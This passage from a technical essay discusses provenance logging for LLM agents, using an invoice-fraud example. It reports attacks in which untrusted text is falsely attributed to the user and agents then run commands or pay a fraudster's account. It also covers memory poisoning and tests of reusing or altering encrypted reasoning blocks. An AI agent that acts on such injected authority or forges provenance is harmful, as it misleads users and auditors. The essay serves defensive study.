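Once a summary attributed the approval to the user, later agents acted on it as often as on a real one. The text was still there after five rounds of summarizing. Dabirsiaghi also ran one harness in full. The agent ran the untrusted command in three of six sessions, and in none of five other sessions that lacked the false approval.

The harness still has the user's real messages, so it can check the summary against them. Requiring an exact match rejected at least 72% of legitimate content, because summaries paraphrase. A looser check tested whether a statement was closer to the untrusted text than to anything the user had written. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content, though nobody had adapted the attacks to evade it. Keeping the roles separate from the start is simpler and worked better.

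Long-term memory, which agents carry from one session to the next, has the same weakness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. In its tests on two agents, attackers who could only supply outside content got it into memory about half the time. False entries often affect what an agent later writes. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), agents built on four frameworks repeated false claims from session memory in 67% to 93% of their responses.

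Models can also write unsupported memories without an attacker. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that models had written from ordinary conversations, each with citations to the passages behind it. Many seemed unsupported by the cited passages alone. For about 60% of these, a search of the earlier conversation found support that the citations had missed. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported after the search. Models that decided which memories to keep accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. Models also judged which memories were supported, so the exact figures are uncertain.

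Many unsupported memories combine true statements into a false one. For example, a user mentions a new job and a move to Boston, and the memory records that the user moved because of the job. The summary in the invoice run could lead to the same mistake because it mentions the matching order and the account together. Even if every digit were labelled with its correct origin, a later reader could easily conclude that the order had confirmed the account too.

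## What the software around the model needs to record

The invoice summary alone doesn't show that the order record contained no bank account. The harness could have recorded that fact, because it gave the model all its text and received every token the model sampled. A provenance record is a log, kept outside the model's text, of the producer and content origin of each stretch of tokens. A new stretch begins wherever the producer or content origin changes, so a prefill and the model's continuation are separate stretches even within one turn.

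### From disputes to fields

Suppose the supplier complains that no money has arrived, and the account ending 9902 turns out to belong to a fraudster. The people involved will disagree about what happened, and the record should contain whatever would settle the disagreement.

The user may deny having approved the account. To check this, an investigator needs a record of who or what produced each stretch of text, and of whether someone typed its tokens, the model sampled them, a grammar forced them, a tool returned them, or software inserted or edited them. A role tag isn't enough, because the user tag can cover both a "yes" that someone typed and a "yes" that a script inserted. With this record, the "Please deploy" that Dwyer never sent would appear either as sampled text or as text the harness inserted.

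The company that supplied the model may deny that the model sampled the account number. Settling this requires a record of the exact token IDs, the model version and the sampling settings. The text alone is not enough because different tokens can decode to the same text. The settings determine which tokens the software could have drawn. One common setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.99 and the model gives a digit a probability of 0.995, that digit is the only candidate, so the software would always draw it.

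The record could also store the probability of each sampled token. When a model copies 9902 from its summary, each digit should have a probability close to 1. When it makes up 4417, each digit might have a probability of about 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 for all four. Low probabilities wouldn't prove that the model invented the number, but an investigator could use them to decide which numbers to check.

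To find out where the number came from, the investigator needs to know which tool call each result answers and which earlier stretches of text each new stretch derives from. The harness can't observe derivation directly, so each link should record whether it comes from a rule, a later estimate or the model's own citation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls this information "provenance origin". The survey also distinguishes influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the invoice run, the order record influenced the summary but supports only the amount, and the link between them should record both facts.

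The record needs one field for how much authority the agent has to act on a stretch of text and another for who decided this. If a person approved the account, the record should identify the exact text that person saw, so that the approval can't apply to a number changed afterwards.

Finally, the record should let people check whether the history changed during the run. For every rewrite, including accidental deletions, it should list the text removed, the text that replaced it, and the software or person responsible. When a fault in Claude Code was dropping the model's earlier reasoning, Anthropic had trouble reproducing it because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the fault in most command-line sessions. A list of what each request left out would have shown the missing reasoning directly.

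### Four entries from the invoice run

The table shows entries for four stretches, numbered by their step in the run. A full entry would contain all the token IDs, but the table gives only those for 9902, as Qwen2.5 encodes it.

| Field | Request (r2) | Email (r4) | Summary (r7) | Payment call (r8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs for the account | None | 24, 24, 15, 17 | 24, 24, 15, 17 | 24, 24, 15, 17 |
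| Producer | User | Email tool | Model | Model |
| How the tokens arose | Typed | Returned | Sampled, then inserted by the harness into a new context | Sampled |
| Model and settings | None | None | Model version, temperature 1, top-p 0.99 | Model version, temperature 1, top-p 0.99 |
| Call it answers | None | r3 | None | None |
| Derived from | None | The sender's message | r2 for the task, r4 for the amount and account, r6 for the amount | r2 for the task, r7 for both numbers |
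| Authority, and who assigned it | May instruct the agent (developer) | None (developer) | None (developer) | r2 covers the amount; nobody has approved the account |
| What it replaced | Nothing | Nothing | r3 to r6 | Nothing |

To find out what the model could read when it made the payment, an investigator starts at r8 and goes back to the last rewrite. When it paid, the model had the system text, the request and the summary in its context. The email and the order record were no longer there, but the log still has both. The order record in r6 contains no account.

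The record would also distinguish the two runs with the account ending in 4417 by showing that the model sampled the number in one and the harness inserted it in the other. The entry for the inserted number would list the contract as its origin if the clerk's software supplied that information.

### Protecting the record

A log is of little use if one side can quietly change it once a dispute begins. Append-only storage accepts new entries and refuses to alter old ones, but an administrator may be able to get around this. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The fingerprint of entry rₙ also covers the fingerprint before it:

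hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes 9902 to 5518 in r4, then h₄ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute them all. The harness should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, who needs to keep only 32 bytes.

Digital signatures show who vouched for an entry. Each signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The email service would sign the message it returned, the server running the model would sign the sampled tokens, and the user's device would sign the typed request. The harness would sign only the text it inserted. If the harness held everyone's keys, it could forge any entry, and the signatures would add no protection beyond what the hash chain already provides.

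A signature should also cover the entry's place in the run. OpenAI and Anthropic give developers the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back on later turns. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, reports that both companies' systems rejected blocks he had altered but accepted unaltered ones in other conversations and even from other accounts. An authentic block was therefore no evidence that the model had reasoned this way in the conversation where the block appeared.

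Even a signature that covers all this doesn't show that a text is true or harmless. Suppose the fraudster registers a web domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter and emails the invoice from there. The fraudster's mail server signs the message, the email tool signs what it returned, and the model's server signs the summary and the payment call. Every signature is valid, and the money still goes to the fraudster. The signatures would help the investigator trace 9902 to that domain and rule out the harness as the forger, but somebody would still have to find out whose account it was.

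### What developers can record from closed models

Developers who use a closed model can't fill in every field of the record. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's full reasoning is returned encrypted in a field called the signature, which the company uses to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. Green found what appeared to be encrypted data with a built-in check against changes, but no actual digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can verify this kind of data, so an outside auditor would need Anthropic's help.

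Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning as readable text. Developers can request a summary, but a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it. A log that stored the summary as Claude's chain of thought would attribute it to the wrong model and would contain none of the reasoning tokens Claude sampled.

Since Green's tests, Anthropic has limited blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 to the account that produced them or a linked one. It has also begun checking whether the text before a block has changed, to stop outsiders from editing a conversation to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

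The check also gives developers some evidence about edited history. If the system accepts a block and the model uses it, nothing before that block has changed since Claude wrote it. But if developers choose to have failing blocks dropped, the request succeeds without them. Anthropic lists the dropped blocks in its response, and a provenance record should keep that list. A check can also fail without tampering. According to Anthropic, the reasoning in recent turns fails the check if the developer's own software has summarized the older turns. The check also doesn't detect a false user message that was there from the start, because that message never changes.

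The developer's copy of a conversation can also differ from what the model read. Anthropic applies its context editing on the server, while the developer keeps the full history. With OpenAI's models, a developer can continue from an earlier response by giving its identifier, but OpenAI doesn't carry over the earlier instructions. A log of identifiers alone therefore wouldn't show which instructions the model received. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes a tool that helps find accidental changes by comparing a request with the previous one and reporting where they diverge. The tool is meant for developers whose costs have risen unexpectedly, but an investigator could use it to find an edited message.

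Some restrictions simplify the record. Claude models have rejected prefills since version 4.6, so the clerk could not have started Claude's reply with 4417. The newest ones also reject forced tool calls and non-default sampling settings. Their default top-p is 0.99, so a digit to which the model assigns a probability above 99% is effectively certain to appear.

Token IDs are harder to get. Anthropic's responses contain text and token counts. OpenAI lists encrypted reasoning and log probabilities for assistant messages as optional outputs, but not token IDs. When the IDs are missing, a developer should store the exact text and mark the IDs as unavailable, because re-encoding the text could produce tokens that the model never sampled. Providers could solve this without revealing any reasoning by signing a fingerprint of the IDs. Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can copy the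 IDs from their own server.

### Existing formats

Several existing formats cover part of such a record. The oldest is W3C PROV, a general standard for recording where data came from. It describes entities (pieces of data), activities (which use or generate entities) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the invoice run, the email would be an entity, and the call that fetched it would be an activity.

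Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the standard to language model agents. Their software records each model call's prompt, response, model name, provider, and settings such as temperature, and links the call to the tool that relied on it. They demonstrated it on a 3D printing process for metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPT-4o chooses how to print each layer. Each decision influences the next, so one error can affect many layers, and an engineer can use the links to trace a bad layer back to an earlier prompt. The live connection to the printer's sensors was still under development. The format stores each prompt as a single object, so the user's request, the email and the order record would have shared one entry when the model wrote the summary.

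*From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes a more detailed graph, in which a single tool parameter such as 9902 can have its own node. The paper also reviews 71 works, few of which reported any protection of their logs against tampering.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI, though its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marked the format for model calls as still in development. The conventions represent the chat history sent to a model as a list of messages, each with a role, and an identifier connects a tool's result to the call it answers. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that stores this history optional, so a developer has to switch it on before anything goes wrong. Each event contains the whole input, so comparing two of them would reveal that the history had been rewritten, but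 not who rewrote it. Codex's note about the working directory would appear as a user message, just like the words the user typed.

The strongest protection comes from a system for checking bills. Many agents reach their models through a broker, a company that passes each call to one of several providers. Du, Feng and colleagues point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) that a broker could charge twice for one call and leave out another. Each receipt would still be genuine, and the total would match the receipts listed.

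In the TokenProv system, the user signs a policy that limits which models the agent may use and how much it may spend. The harness and the broker both sign each call as it passes between them, and so do the broker and the provider. The provider's receipt ties the charge to the model, its settings and the tokens it processed. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. If the broker leaves out a call, anyone who kept a copy of the signed handoff can send it to the auditor. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks, even though all used valid signatures.

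Joint signatures would also help in the invoice dispute. If the email tool and the harness both signed the returned email, the signatures would show that the tool had returned 9902 and that the harness had received it.

| Format | Smallest unit | Fields it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT | A whole prompt, response or tool result | Token IDs, how tokens arose, authority, rewrites |
| The survey's graph | A document, claim or tool parameter | Token IDs, authority |
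| OpenTelemetry's messages | A part of a message | Token IDs, how tokens arose, derivation, authority, who made a rewrite |
| TokenProv | A model call | Producer of each stretch, how tokens arose, derivation of content, authority of text within a call |

Developers could add most of the missing fields to PROV or OpenTelemetry, since both allow extensions. Getting the harness to collect the information while the agent runs is harder.

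### Storage, speed and privacy

The log takes little storage if it avoids repetition. An agent usually resends its whole context with every call. If 100 calls each add 2,000 tokens, the final context has 200,000 tokens, but saving every prompt in full would store 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million. The software can instead store each stretch of text once and list which stretches each prompt contained. At four bytes per token ID, the text then takes up 0.8 megabytes instead of about 40. A fingerprint and a signature add about 100 bytes to each entry.

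Signing doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Du and colleagues found that it added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and that throughput was between 94% and 107% of an unprotected system's. In a stricter version, the provider also proves mathematically that it counted the tokens correctly. This took 1.2 seconds in a run of eight calls, but only 9 milliseconds when the provider postponed the proofs until an audit.

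Privacy is a more serious problem. The log keeps the supplier's email long after the agent's context has lost it, and someone may have the right to have it deleted. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, so the harness can store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. But a fingerprint of the four digits alone would not hide them, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities and compare. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the harness stores that number with the text and deletes both together.

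The account number is harder to delete because it appears in the email, the summary and the payment call, and possibly in encrypted reasoning that the developer can't search. Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret from a conversation to also remove every reasoning block after it. The links between stretches would help a developer find the readable copies.

Even in a log without any text, token counts and timestamps may need protection. Green found that the amount of hidden reasoning, or just the time it took, could leak information that a model had instructions to keep secret. The provider may also keep its own copy of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 require data retention for 30 days unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception.

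### When only the final text survives

Some companies will delete or redact their logs for these reasons, and people often paste text into reports outside the system that produced it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could still work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text.

Their method has to be in place before the agents write anything. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. The pattern changes with the preceding words, so readers don't notice it. An auditor who has all the keys computes a score xⱼ(a) for how well token j fits agent a's pattern. One token says very little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

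f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), summed over the tokens in the window

The agent with the highest average probably wrote the text, and a sudden change in its lead over the others marks where another agent's text begins.

With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. Two earlier methods for marking text, which Nian and colleagues adapted to the task, reached 74% to 84%. Language models that judged from the text alone stayed below 33%. The marking did not significantly change the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems.

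Nian and colleagues then removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tested whether three existing methods could identify the agent responsible. The methods were right at most 4% of the time without names, and 22% to 24% of the time with the names that the marking recovered. The marking is therefore useful when there is no log, but it is a poor substitute for one, because the methods were right 33% to 54% of the time on marked transcripts with the names intact.

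It also requires every agent to cooperate. Heavy rewording gradually destroys the signal, and Nian and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could remove or forge it.

The signal would help little with the invoice. When a model is almost certain to write 9902, a slight change to its probabilities won't change the digits, so they carry practically no trace of who wrote them. Copied passages cause a different problem, because the score depends only on the words and the key. If a parent agent repeats a subagent's paragraph word for word, the auditor will attribute it to the subagent, which is correct for the content origin but wrong for the producer. The method also assigns every segment to one of the agents with a key, so it would name an agent even for a sentence the user typed.
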